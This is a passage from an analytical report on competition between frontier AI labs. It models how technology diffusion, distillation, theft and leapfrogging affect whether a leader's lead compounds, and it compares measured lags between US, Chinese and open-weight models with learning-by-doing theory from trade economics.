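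With such a weak follower, the leader can slow down a great deal without losing its lead. At full speed it spends half its compute on capability research, but about 0.86 percent would be enough to stay ahead indefinitely. At 0.85 percent, its takeoff lasts 46.9 months, and the follower catches up just as the takeoff ends.

A follower that overtakes a paused leader may still lose the race. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader pauses for 36 months while the follower secretly continues. The follower passes the leader during the pause, but then it has nothing to copy and must rely on its own research. The leader restarts and still finishes first, at month 39.6.

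The catch-up time also depends on when the follower starts. If both sides pause and the follower secretly breaks the agreement, it needs 12 months to catch up if it starts when the pause begins, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. The capability gap stays the same during the pause, but the follower's compute grows.

The 81 percent is calculated from two judgments by the AI Futures Project, the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time, not from measurements of diffusion. It is sensitive to both judgments. In the version with constant speeds, if catching up takes 12 months, diffusion supplies 94 percent of the follower's progress with a four-month lag and 58 percent with an eight-month lag. With a six-month lag and an eight-month catch-up time, the share falls to about 45 percent. The length of the takeoff matters much less. When Gan doubles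 it from 18 to 36 months, the diffusion rate is 11.2 percent per month and the share is 82 percent.

### Slowing diffusion or slowing the follower's research

A leader or its government can lengthen the catch-up time by reducing leaks or by holding back the follower's own research. Differentiating the formula for T shows how much a small cut achieves:

- A 1 percent cut in the follower's own research lengthens the catch-up time by 1 percent of the lag.
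- A 1 percent cut in diffusion lengthens it by 1 percent of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag.

With a catch-up time of 12 months and a lag of six, a 10 percent cut in either diffusion or own research adds about 0.6 months. With a lag of four months, the cut in diffusion adds 0.8 months and the cut in own research adds 0.4. With a lag of eight months, the cut in diffusion adds 0.4 months and the cut in own research adds 0.8.

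Larger cuts require the full model, in which halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time. The formula for constant speeds would give 4.3 months because it omits the acceleration of the follower's own research, which partly makes up for the lost diffusion. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5 months, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3.

Gan uses the cut in diffusion to represent better security for algorithmic secrets and the other two to represent restrictions on chips. The comparison doesn't show which policy is better, because Gan doesn't model what either would cost or whether it is feasible.

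### A race at full speed

If neither side slows down, the capability gap grows despite diffusion at Gan's rate. A rough numerical integration of Gan's equations over the 18-month takeoff puts the gap on the capability index at 0.058 at the start, 0.10 after six months, 0.19 after twelve and 0.65 at the end. The gap widens about elevenfold, while the lag falls from six months to roughly five.

Most of the widening comes from acceleration. If the leader's progress and the follower's own research stayed at their initial rates, the gap would settle at about 0.10.

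Diffusion still makes a large difference in this race. Without it, the same follower would finish about 19 months behind the leader and would not have reached the leader's starting level. But diffusion is a poor substitute for compute. A follower with as much compute as the leader and no diffusion would finish only 1.9 months behind.

### When a lead compounds despite diffusion

In Gan's model, the follower's research is far weaker than the leader's. To isolate the effect of diffusion, suppose two labs are identical except that one is ahead. They have the same chips, and each lab's own AI models do all its research.

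1. Without diffusion, the capability gap, x, grows at the rate p × g × x while it is small, where p is the acceleration exponent and g is the leader's growth rate.
2. Diffusion adds δ × x to the follower's growth rate.
3. The gap therefore changes at the rate

 dx/dt = (p × g − δ) × x.

The lead compounds only if p × g is greater than δ. If p is zero, the gap stays constant without diffusion, so any diffusion shrinks it. If p is negative, the gap shrinks even without diffusion, and diffusion makes it shrink faster.

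The condition is easier to understand in terms of the lag. A small capability gap equals the leader's growth rate times the lag. Diffusion shortens the lag at the rate δ, however fast the labs are growing, while the growth rate rises at the rate p × g. The gap widens when the growth rate rises faster than the lag shortens.

Gan's diffusion rate of 10.6 percent per month is 1.27 a year. Gan's index rises in proportion to the logarithm of research productivity, so the rate can be used for x if research productivity rises with a fixed power of the software level. With p = 0.3, g has to exceed 1.27 / 0.3 = 4.2 a year for the lead to compound, so software has to double in less than about two months. The table gives the threshold doubling time for other values.

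| p | Diffusion of 10.6% a month | Diffusion of 5.3% a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7 months | 1.3 months |
| 0.3 | 2.0 months | 3.9 months |
| 0.5 | 3.3 months | 6.5 months |

If software doubles every six months and p is 0.3, diffusion of 3.5 percent of the gap per month is enough to stop the lead from compounding. But a constant diffusion rate δ can do this only until growth becomes too fast. For any positive p, p × g equals 1 divided by the time left until the leader's explosion date, so the gap starts to widen when the time left falls below 1/δ, which is 9.4 months at Gan's rate.

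Access to the leader's released models raises the threshold further. The condition becomes g × (λ(1 − s) − β) > δ, where s is the access share. With λ = 1.3 and β = 1, so that p is again 0.3, and an access share of only 10 percent, software must double in less than 1.1 months to meet the condition.

Two labs with different resources can have a lasting gap without any acceleration. If research alone would make the leader grow faster than the follower by a constant amount, the gap x settles at that amount divided by the diffusion rate δ, so halving δ doubles the gap.

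### Fixed delays and growing secrecy

Diffusion might instead work like a delay, with each of the leader's discoveries reaching the follower after D months. This could describe methods that a lab publishes or that departing staff take with them. The lag can never exceed D, and it falls below D only if the follower makes progress of its own that the leader lacks. With a constant lag, the capability gap widens whenever growth is accelerating, however slow that growth is, so there is no threshold like the one for proportional diffusion.

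The two forms also differ in what happens when a leader halts. With a fixed delay, the follower catches up within D months, because the leader's last discoveries reach it as quickly as the first. So a lag of six months could not occur with a catch-up time of 12 months.

If D is zero, neither lab can get ahead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) considers this case, in which every lab publishes its capability findings immediately. Three labs that would otherwise race through the takeoff in 18 months then take 69 months, which is the pace they would choose together. They slow down because they have no lead to win and because each lab's research adds to the danger at every lab's frontier, including its own. Gan notes that real releases come late, leave some research private and also reach foreign rivals. The case still shows a limitation of the follower equation,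 because the amount of diffusion may change how hard the leader works.

The diffusion rate may also fall as labs become more secretive. According to The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*, Anthropic and OpenAI have acted against distillation in recent months, and many Chinese developers have turned to Google's models. A crackdown by one lab may therefore protect its own lead but do little to slow the follower, which can copy from another lab nearly as good.

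The table compares these possibilities for two identical labs with p = 0.3, where the leader's software initially doubles every six months. The leader starts three months ahead, except in the last row, where the delay keeps the lag at one month. Each entry is the leader's software level divided by the follower's.

| Diffusion | Start | 1 year | 1.9 years | 2.3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 1.7 | 3.9 | 65 |
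| 10.6% of the gap a month | 1.39 | 1.17 | 1.14 | 1.5 |
| 10.6% a month at first, halving every year | 1.39 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 4.2 |
| Everything arrives after one month | 1.12 | 1.21 | 1.7 | 7.5 |

With constant diffusion, the gap narrows for about 19 months and then widens, although the lag keeps shrinking, to less than five days in the last column. If diffusion halves every year, the gap starts to widen after about 11 months. A one-month delay keeps the labs closer at first but eventually leaves a larger gap than either kind of proportional diffusion.

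### Diffusion that depends on distance

A follower that is far behind has more to copy but may be less able to use what it copies. Economists have studied both effects in countries that adopt foreign technology. In 1966, Richard Nelson and Edmund Phelps proposed that a country's productivity grows faster the further it is behind the technological frontier, and that education determines how quickly it closes the gap. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2002) compares this model with a "logistic" version in which a large gap slows diffusion.

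Let R be the leader's level divided by the follower's, and c the strength of diffusion. In the Nelson-Phelps version, diffusion adds c × (R − 1) to the follower's growth rate. This boost grows without limit as the gap widens, so the follower always ends up growing as fast as the leader, however weak its own research. In the logistic version, diffusion adds c × (1 − 1/R), which never exceeds c. If the leader's annual growth rate from its own research exceeds the follower's by more than c, the follower falls further behind forever. This resembles Bostrom's cyclist, who drops too far back to be sheltered by the leader.

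Suppose the leader's research doubles its software every six months and the follower's own research does so every year, so their growth rates differ by about 0.7 a year before diffusion. The table gives the long-run ratio of their software levels. The middle column uses the form from the last few sections, in which diffusion is proportional to x, the logarithm of R.

| Strength of diffusion (per year) | Nelson-Phelps | Proportional to x | Logistic |
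|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 4.0 | grows without limit |

The three forms are almost the same when the gap between the labs is small, so the condition p × g > δ then applies to all of them. They differ in whether a lab that has fallen well behind can recover. Choosing between them would be hard with data from labs only months apart.

Benhabib and Spiegel's data on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995 favored the logistic version. In a preliminary draft, they estimated that a country needed an average of 1.78 years of schooling in 1960 to keep up with US productivity growth. Of the 27 countries below this level, 22 fell further behind over the next 35 years. By 1995 only four countries were below the threshold, which had risen to 1.95 years.

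Leading AI labs all employ highly trained researchers, so a lack of education is unlikely to keep any of them from catching up. A lack of compute might, since some methods are much more useful in large training runs than in small ones. A follower with too few chips could know exactly what the leader does and still gain little from it.

### Limits to copying, and theft

Distillation may also stop working before the follower has drawn level. Sen, Wu and Ziani (2026), in *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?*, model a competitor that buys n tokens of text from the leading company's model and trains its own model on them. The quality of the copy is

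q_max − k / n^t,

where q_max is below the quality of the original, k measures how efficiently the competitor learns from the tokens, and t is between 0 and 1. If t is 0.5, the competitor has to buy four times as many tokens to halve its distance from q_max, and it can never get beyond q_max by copying alone.

A ceiling like this gives a halted leader more time before the follower catches up. In the earlier example with constant speeds, the follower needed 12 months to catch up. If copying can't close the last fifth of the gap, the follower needs nearly 17 months, because it has to close that part through its own research alone.

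In Sen and colleagues' model, the amount of distillation also depends on the leader's price. When that price is low, a small increase makes the competitor distill more, because it has to compete on quality. Above a certain price, the competitor distills less and competes on price instead. The leader can therefore influence the diffusion rate through its prices as well as its security.

Theft of a whole model doesn't fit any of these equations, because it closes the gap at once. Suppose that in Gan's race at full speed, the follower steals the leader's newest model at month 12 and catches up. The follower still has much less compute for research, so it immediately starts to fall behind again. A rough integration gives a gap of about 0.54 by month 18, compared with 0.65 without the theft, and the follower is then more than three months behind. A follower with as much compute as the leader would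 stay level after the same theft.

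## How fast rivals have caught up so far

Gan's diffusion rate depends on a judgment that the follower is six months behind. Researchers can also measure lags directly, at least between models that the public can use.

### The leading labs

Epoch AI tracked which model had the highest score on its capabilities index between March 2023 and June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days. Seventeen models have led since then, for a median of about seven weeks and a maximum of 98 days.

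A lab can stay ahead for much longer than any one of its models, because its newer models often take the lead from its older ones. OpenAI led for about seven months, from April to November 2025, as o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro took the lead one after another.

The table compares labs in mid-June 2026, using Epoch AI's scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro then led with 161.3 points. A follower's lag is the time since any lab first released a model that outscored the follower's best.

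| Lab | Best model | Points behind | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 0.3 | 2 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2 | 4 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 6.7 | 6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen3.7-Max | 8.1 | 7 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.2 | 8.6 | 7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 9.9 | 7 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.6 | 10 |

The scores are uncertain by several points, so OpenAI and Anthropic were effectively level. Three Chinese labs have the same lag despite different scores because the best score rises in steps, and all three labs scored between the same two steps.

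The gaps between labs are smaller when people judge the models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from the Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of models. In March 2026 the top four labs were Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI, and only 22 points separated first from fourth. With that gap, voters would prefer the first-place model to the fourth-place one only 53 percent of the time. DeepSeek was 79 points behind the leader and would still win 39 percent of their contests. The order of the labs also depends on the measure. OpenAI came fourth in the Arena in the same month that its GPT-5.4 Pro took the lead on Epoch AI's index.

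### Open-weight and Chinese models

The four-month average lag for open-weight models comes from a lenient test. Epoch AI re-estimated the scores many times from resampled data and counted an open model as caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5 percent of the samples. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag is six months. The index has recently risen 14 points a year, or 7 points in six months, which is close to the measured gap of 8 points (90 percent interval: 7 to 11).

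In October 2025, Epoch AI put open models three months and 7 points behind closed ones on this index. Open models have not caught up any further since then, and may have fallen slightly further behind.

Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The lag ranged from four months to the 14 months it took a Chinese model to surpass GPT-4. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, so the two comparisons largely cover the same models.

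Other measures give different lags:

- On an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, the best open model in June 2026 was 3.4 months behind, as yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, calculates. The lag had been as long as 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024.
- In hacking tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, adds that the lag is somewhat longer on extended tasks.
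- *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public ones, but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see.

The difference between results on public and private tests suggests that some of the apparent catching up reflects better preparation for known tests. Epoch AI says its own estimate of the gap may be too low, because open-weight developers plausibly tune their models more aggressively to public benchmarks.

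Estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones changed quickly during 2026. In April the US government's AI testing center judged DeepSeek's newest model to be about eight months behind, as Axios reports in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). In July Moonshot announced Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) examines the 35 benchmark results that Moonshot published. On these benchmarks, which Moonshot chose, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, which puts it between two models that Anthropic had released in the previous two months. By September a Mozilla report still put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

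The lag may now be growing again. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

### Do developers gain more from a stronger rival?

In the diffusion equation, a follower progresses faster when the leader is further ahead. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* partly tests this by comparing Arena scores across eight categories, such as coding, math and creative writing, for 106 new flagship models from 12 developers. When a developer was 10 points further behind its best rival in a category, its next flagship improved by an extra 4.8 points there.

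Chance could produce some of this pattern. An unluckily low score makes a developer look further behind and also makes its next model look like a bigger improvement. The researchers split the votes in half at random, scored the same models on each half, and estimated that this effect accounted for about 1 of the 4.8 points.

The result looks like diffusion that closes 48 percent of the gap with each release. But suppose copying really closed a share D of the gap. Then

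new score = own progress + (1 − D) × old score + D × rival's score.

With D = 0.48, each extra point on the rival's score should add about half a point to the developer's next model. When the researchers separated the two scores, an extra point for the rival lowered the next model's score by an estimated 0.08 points (standard error 0.12). That estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a gain of more than 0.15 points is unlikely.

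These developers released a new flagship about every 2.4 months in 2025. At Gan's rate of 10.6 percent a month, diffusion would close about 22 percent of the gap from one release to the next, which is too much to be consistent with the estimate. Developers seem to improve most in the categories where they are weak, whether or not a rival is unusually strong there. They may just have easier gains left in those categories.

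This is still only weak evidence against diffusion, because the calculation removes changes that affect all categories in the same quarter. It would miss any copied method that improved coding, math and writing together, as a better training method might well do.

The leaderboard has also become more crowded, according to the same study. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the top model's lead shrank by 53 percent over the 10th model, 61 percent over the 20th, and 66 percent over the 50th. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Some crowding would occur even if every developer kept the same lag, because tenth place takes a higher score when more developers compete.

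### Converging on one measure and diverging on another

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) returns to the comparison in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* between a developer with fast-growing spending on compute and one with a small fixed budget. It shows that the two developers can converge on one measure and diverge on another.

If a measure has a maximum, such as 100 percent on a test, the gap between two developers always closes eventually because both approach the maximum. If it has no maximum, the gap closes only if the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Most unbounded measures grow faster.

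One of their examples is a task with many steps, where a single error means failure. Suppose the follower always makes twice as many errors per step as the leader, and both error rates fall tenfold.

| | Errors per step (leader, follower) | Success on a 20-step task | Longest task completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1%, 2% | 82%, 67% | 69 steps, 34 steps |
| After | 0.1%, 0.2% | 98%, 96% | 693 steps, 346 steps |

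The gap in success rates shrinks from 15 percentage points to 2, while the gap in task length grows from 35 steps to 347. The ratio of the task lengths stays the same, and so does the lag if errors fall at a steady rate.

Fogelson and colleagues show the same pattern with METR's time horizons, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. They start both developers at GPT-4 and project the same trend at two speeds. The gap in time horizon keeps growing, but the gap in success rate on tasks of a fixed length rises and then falls. This rise and fall takes longer on four-hour tasks than on four-minute ones.

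This may explain why news reports describe a closing gap that Epoch AI's index doesn't show. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Chinese models were 10 to 15 percent behind on average over the previous year, 9 percent in May 2026 and 6 percent in June. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3 percent. If these percentages come mostly from tests scored out of 100, they would shrink as both countries' models approached the maximum, even if the lag stayed constant. Stanford HAI notes that models now take only months to master tests that were meant to challenge them for years.

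The right way to measure the gap between two models depends on how they are used. Fogelson and colleagues give the example of two software engineers. One checks an AI's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes, so the gap between the leader's model and the follower's eventually stops mattering. The other wants to hand over the longest possible projects and keeps benefiting from the better model. A lab that automates its research is probably more like the second engineer, so shrinking gaps on ordinary tests are a poor measure of its advantage.

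### Why a steady lag doesn't reveal the diffusion rate

Even a perfect measure of the lag would leave the diffusion rate unknown. Suppose the leader moves at a constant speed of 1, so that a six-month lag is a gap of 6. The follower's speed is its own research plus diffusion, and the lag is steady if these add up to 1. Many combinations do, including these two:

| Follower's own research | Diffusion per month | Lag so far | If the leader halts | If the leader slows to half speed | If diffusion stops |
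|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.7% of the gap | 6 months | catches up in 6 months | overtakes after 13 months | 7 months behind a year later |
| 0.1 | 15% of the gap | 6 months | catches up in 15 months | never overtakes | 17 months behind a year later |

The two followers would have identical records until something changed. If the leader slowed down, it would lose its lead to the first follower but not to the second. If it improved its security instead, it would soon leave the second far behind but hardly affect the first.

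tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make the same point about a possible American slowdown. They divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part, from China's own chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and the use of American models. What matters for a slowdown is how large the homegrown part is.

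Observers disagree about this and about how much distillation helps. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, emphasizes the labs' own efficiency. If the crackdown on distillation ended all diffusion, the second follower in the table would fall from six months behind to nine in just over three months, and the first would take two and a half years. But China's labs are also losing access to chips, which slows their own research, so a longer lag wouldn't show whether the crackdown or the loss of chips caused it.

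Public data also omit the leader's unreleased models. A forum comment, *It seems to me that the gap between US and Chinese models*, estimates the US–China gap at under two months based on released models, but about six months if Anthropic's unreleased Mythos model is counted. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, matched a Claude model from February, when Anthropic already had the much stronger Mythos internally.

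Differences in compute also make the lag harder to interpret. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored about the same in April 2026 as GPT-5 had eight and a half months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used about a seventh as much training compute as OpenAI used for GPT-5, although it calls its GPT-5 figure speculative. If software improves tenfold a year, OpenAI would have needed about ten months to cut the compute required by the same factor. DeepSeek's software may therefore have been as good as OpenAI's, and its lag in capability may have been due entirely to having less compute. However, distillation could also have reduced the compute DeepSeek needed.

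Most of these lags date from before AI sped up research much. Epoch AI's US–China figures end in December 2025 and its latest open-weight figures are from May 2026, while METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had doubled dates from autumn 2026.

Followers kept up with an earlier acceleration. The best score on the capabilities index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. If open-weight developers had continued at the old pace, they would have fallen about 11 months further behind over the next two years. Their lag barely changed, so they must have sped up almost as much as the leaders. But that acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which other labs soon learned to build. Followers may find it harder to match a leader whose unreleased models speed up its research.

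## Learning by doing and leapfrogging in trade and growth theory

The record of competition between AI labs covers only a few years, but economists have studied self-reinforcing leads for decades. Much of their work concerns learning by doing, in which producers become more productive by producing more. A country or firm that starts early has more experience, so it can sell at lower prices, win more business and gain still more experience. The economic work discussed here dates from the 1980s and 1990s and deals with countries and manufacturers. The comparisons with AI labs are this report's own.

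### How early experience locks in a lead

In the usual learning curve, each doubling of cumulative output cuts costs by the same percentage. Productivity is then proportional to K^b, where K is experience and b is the strength of learning. If each doubling cuts costs by 20 percent, b is 0.32.

Krugman (1987), in *The narrow moving band, the Dutch disease, and the competitive consequences*, showed that learning tends to reinforce existing patterns of trade. A country that already makes a product gets better at making it, so production stays there. In a simple version with two countries,

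K_home = home output so far + θ × foreign output so far,

where theta (θ) is the share of learning that spills across the border. The foreign country's experience follows the same rule in reverse. Home producers can undercut foreign ones as long as

(K_home / K_foreign)^b > home wage / foreign wage.

If home makes the whole world's supply, each unit adds 1 to home's experience and θ to the foreign country's, so the ratio of home to foreign experience approaches 1/θ and home's productivity advantage approaches θ^(−b). If wages stay constant, home keeps the industry for good when its advantage exceeds the ratio of home to foreign wages both at the start and in this limit. With b = 0.32 and θ = 0.25, home's wages can be up to 56 percent higher than wages abroad. If half of all learning spills over, they can be up to 25 percent higher.

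Lock-in occurs because the follower stops producing and therefore stops learning. In the table, the leader starts with two units of experience and the follower with one, and each gains one unit for every year it produces.

| | Leader's productivity divided by follower's |
|---|---|
| Start | 1.25 |
| After 8 years, both produce, no spillover | 1.03 |
| After 8 years, only the leader produces, no spillover | 2.09 |
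| After 8 years, only the leader produces, a quarter of learning spills over | 1.47 |

If both go on producing, the lead almost disappears, because a head start of one unit matters less and less as experience accumulates.

The law of motion for software leads to the same conclusion. With a fixed workforce, output is proportional to productivity, just as research effort is proportional to the software level under full automation. The learning curve is therefore a special case of the law, with lambda equal to 1 and the returns parameter, r, equal to b. If costs fall 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative output, r is only 0.32. Costs would have to fall by more than half with each doubling for a lead to compound between two otherwise equal producers that both stay in business.

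For AI labs, the question is therefore whether a follower has to stop doing frontier research. Losing customers doesn't force it to stop, as long as investors, a parent company or a government pay for its chips. But a follower that depends on sales could run out of money for chips, and then lose the ability to learn. In that case, a lead could grow even if r were well below 1.

### What happens when learning runs out

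Young (1991), in *Learning by Doing and the Dynamic Effects of International Trade*, assumed instead that a producer eventually learns everything there is to learn about making a given product. Some industrial studies had found learning curves that flattened out this way, though Young considered most of the empirical work too careless to settle the question. Improvements after a technology's introduction can still be large. In one study of oil refining that Young cites, costs fell 1.5 percent a year while companies were introducing new processes and 4.5 percent a year as they improved them.

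Young ranks products by sophistication. At any time, a country has nothing left to learn about the products below a certain level, T, but still learns from making those above it. What it learns from making one product also helps it make the others above T, but this knowledge does not spread to other countries. As T rises, the country drops old products and takes up more advanced ones, so the pattern of trade keeps changing.

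It would be natural to expect this to weaken the leader's position, since the follower can go on learning about products that have nothing more to teach the leader. In Young's model, the gap between two countries of equal size widens anyway:

1. Without trade, half of each country's workers make products that still offer something to learn. Both countries advance at the same speed, so the gap in T stays constant. T is on a logarithmic scale, like the capability gap x, so this is the same result as when the acceleration exponent, p, is zero.
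2. With trade, the two countries compete most directly in the follower's most advanced products, which are among the leader's least advanced ones.
3. This competition pushes the leader's workers into more advanced products, where they still learn, and the follower's workers into older ones, where they don't.
4. The leader therefore advances faster than it would without trade, and the follower advances more slowly.

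A tiny advantage, such as one from a temporary subsidy, is enough to start this process. The follower can catch up only if it has a much larger workforce and starts only slightly behind. In Young's equations, its workforce must be more than 2 + w times the leader's, where w is the leader's wage divided by the follower's. Young describes the required workforce as several orders of magnitude larger than the leader's, but slightly more than three times is enough if the gap is very small. If the leader's wages are twice as high, the follower needs more than four times as many workers.

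Limits to learning therefore don't close the gap if there is always another product to learn about and the leader gets to it first. When two labs share a software ceiling, the follower does catch up, but only because the leader has nothing to move on to beyond the ceiling.

A process like Young's could occur between labs if the leader sold long, difficult projects while the follower competed on price for routine work. If labs learn from deployment, as RAND's two-bloc model assumes, the leader would then learn more from its customers than the follower would. But firms in Young's model have no reason to make an advanced product at a loss, because whatever they learn spreads to every other firm in the country. A lab keeps much of what it learns, so a follower may choose to train frontier models long before it can sell them at a profit.

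Young's follow-up, *Invention and Bounded Learning by Doing* (1991), adds costly invention to the model. In a small market, invention earns little, so a shortage of inventions limits growth. In a large market, inventions outpace society's experience in using them, and returns to further invention fall until growth proceeds at the pace of learning. If AI made new research methods very easy to invent, labs might similarly spend most of their time testing and using them. Better tools for invention would then help the leader less than the software returns suggest.

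### How a leader can fall behind

Growth models of this kind fit some historical cases, including Britain's growing lead early in the Industrial Revolution and America's in the first half of the twentieth century. But Britain eventually lost its lead, as the Dutch had before it. In *Leapfrogging in International Competition*, Brezis, Krugman and Tsiddon (1993) proposed that the leader's success with one technology can keep it from adopting the next.

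The model has two countries with equal workforces, which the paper calls Britain and the United States. Both are equally good at producing food, but Britain is better at manufacturing. Manufacturers learn by doing, with diminishing returns, and everything they learn becomes available to other firms in the same country but not abroad. For example:

1. Using the old technology, a British worker makes 10 units of manufactured goods and an American makes 4. Consumers spend two thirds of their income on manufactures, so Britain makes all the manufactures and America grows all the food. British workers earn two thirds of world income and American workers one third, which makes British wages twice as high.
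2. A new technology appears, with which an inexperienced worker in either country makes 6 units.
3. A British firm that switched would get 6 units per worker instead of 10, so British firms keep the old technology.
4. An American firm pays half as much per worker. If the American wage is 1, a unit costs it 1/6, or 0.17, compared with 2/10, or 0.20, in Britain. The American firm enters the market.
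5. American firms learn quickly because the technology is new to them, while the British have little left to learn about theirs.

In general, if consumers spend a share μ (mu) of their income on manufactures, leapfrogging can begin when

(1 − μ)/μ < new technology's starting productivity / leader's current productivity < 1.

The left side is the follower's wage divided by the leader's. In the example, the condition is 0.5 < 0.6 < 1. If the new technology started at 4, it would be too unproductive for even the Americans to adopt, and if it started at 11, the British would adopt it too.

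The next table follows the example, assuming for simplicity that British productivity stays at 10.

| Stage | American productivity | British wage divided by American wage |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new technology | 4 | 2.0 |
| American firms adopt it | 6 | 1.7 |
| They gain experience | 8 | 1.25 |
| America draws level | 10 | 1.0 |
| Roles fully reversed | 20 | 0.5 |

After America has drawn level, a British firm that switched on its own would still start at 6, so British firms keep the old technology. Even a firm that expected the new technology to overtake the old one would do best to wait while other firms bore the cost of learning, then switch. Every firm can reason this way, so none goes first. Brezis and colleagues point out that a well-informed government could make the country better off by paying firms to switch early.

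They list four conditions for leapfrogging:

- Wage costs are much higher in the leading country than in the challenger.
- Experienced producers at first find the new technology less productive than the old one.
- Experience with the old technology is not much use with the new one.
- The new technology can eventually become substantially more productive than the old one.

The historical income figures in the paper are consistent with this pattern. Income per person was 53 percent higher in the Netherlands than in Britain in 1700, but Britain was 14 percent ahead by 1820. Britain was still 27 percent ahead of the United States in 1870, but by 1950 the United States was 53 percent ahead. The paper attributes the first change to cotton spinning, which the poorer English took up while the Dutch, already leading in shipping, banking and trade, had little interest in it. But the figures show only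 that leadership changed, and many other things happened in those centuries. The paper also suggested that Japan might be overtaking the United States, which didn't happen.

Brezis and Krugman later extended the mechanism from countries to cities to explain urban decline. High rents and congestion in an established city can have the same effect as high wages.

### Applying the conditions to labs

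The closest equivalents at AI labs are these:

| In the trade model | At an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Experience with the old technology | Methods, code and data built around the established approach |
| High wages in the leading country | Revenue the leader loses if it moves chips away from its best product |
| New technology | A training method or model design that starts out worse but has more room to improve |

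Wages matter less for labs. An American manufacturer has to undercut the British from the start, and can do so only because its wages are lower. A lab with outside funding doesn't have to undercut anyone, so it gains from a new method as soon as that method works better than its own old one, even if the leader's old method is better still. For leapfrogging, the new method therefore has to start at a level between the follower's and the leader's.

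This range is narrow when two labs are close in capability. If the follower is six months behind and software doubles every year, the leader is 1.41 times as capable, so the new method must start between 71 and 100 percent of the leader's level. If the leader is four times as capable, the range is 25 to 100 percent. A compounding lead therefore gives rivals more methods worth trying that the leader may ignore.

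The leader can avoid the mistake of ignoring them. A British worker who tries the new technology makes 6 units that day instead of 10, because workers learn the technology by producing with it. But a lab can keep serving customers with its old model while its researchers work on the new method. It also keeps much of what they learn, so its managers can accept an initial loss for a later gain, as the government in the trade model could.

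The leader's automated researchers may also be useful for developing the new method. In Brezis and colleagues' model, leapfrogging requires that experience with the old technology be of little use with the new one, which is plausible for shipping and cotton spinning. But an AI that is good at writing code and running experiments keeps those skills when its developers study a different way to train models.

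The law of motion shows how much this matters. Suppose the leader's software level is 10 and the follower's is 4. Either lab would start at level 6 if it adopted a new method. AI does all the research, both labs have the same chips, lambda and beta are 1, and the follower's software doubles every six months once it adopts the new method. The leader's old method has stopped improving, and neither lab copies the other.

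The follower reaches level 10 after 4.4 months. If the leader immediately puts all its research into the new method, it reaches that level in 3.5 months, because its level-10 models do the research. The leader is still ahead, but its advantage has fallen from 2.5 times to 1.12 times.

The leader loses its lead in this example in any of three cases:

- It waits more than about a month before starting. If it waits three months, it ends up two months behind.
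- It starts at once but puts less than 78 percent of its research effort into the new method.
- Its old models are less than 78 percent as productive at research on the new method as they were on the old one.

The last of these is hard to judge. General skills such as programming should carry over well, but a model's ability to choose useful experiments may depend on the old method. Chips and software that the leader designed for the old method might also be less useful. If research on the new method depended only on chips for experiments, the two labs would reach level 10 together, because better AI would give the leader no advantage.

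The trade model also assumes that the leader has almost stopped improving. A leader whose progress is accelerating is much harder to overtake. If the follower's new method starts at 6 and doubles every four months, while the leader's old method starts at 10 and doubles every six, the follower catches up after about nine months. If the leader's method doubles every three months instead, the follower never catches up. Leapfrogging is therefore most likely when r has fallen below 1 for the old method, or when the old method is close to its ceiling.

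A leading lab, OpenAI, started one recent change of method in AI, the move to reasoning models. This is consistent with the idea that leaders in the field can explore a new approach without giving up the old one. But it is only one case, and reasoning models built on existing language models, so experience with the old technology was very useful. A method that made this experience worthless would be a better test of leapfrogging.

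Location may also affect how well the trade model applies to AI labs. Brezis and colleagues assume that learning stays within a country because experienced people pass on much of it in person. Rival labs in the same city can hire each other's staff, so this knowledge spreads more easily between them than between the United States and China. The model therefore fits a contest between two countries better than one between two neighbouring companies.

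### Learning curves between rival firms

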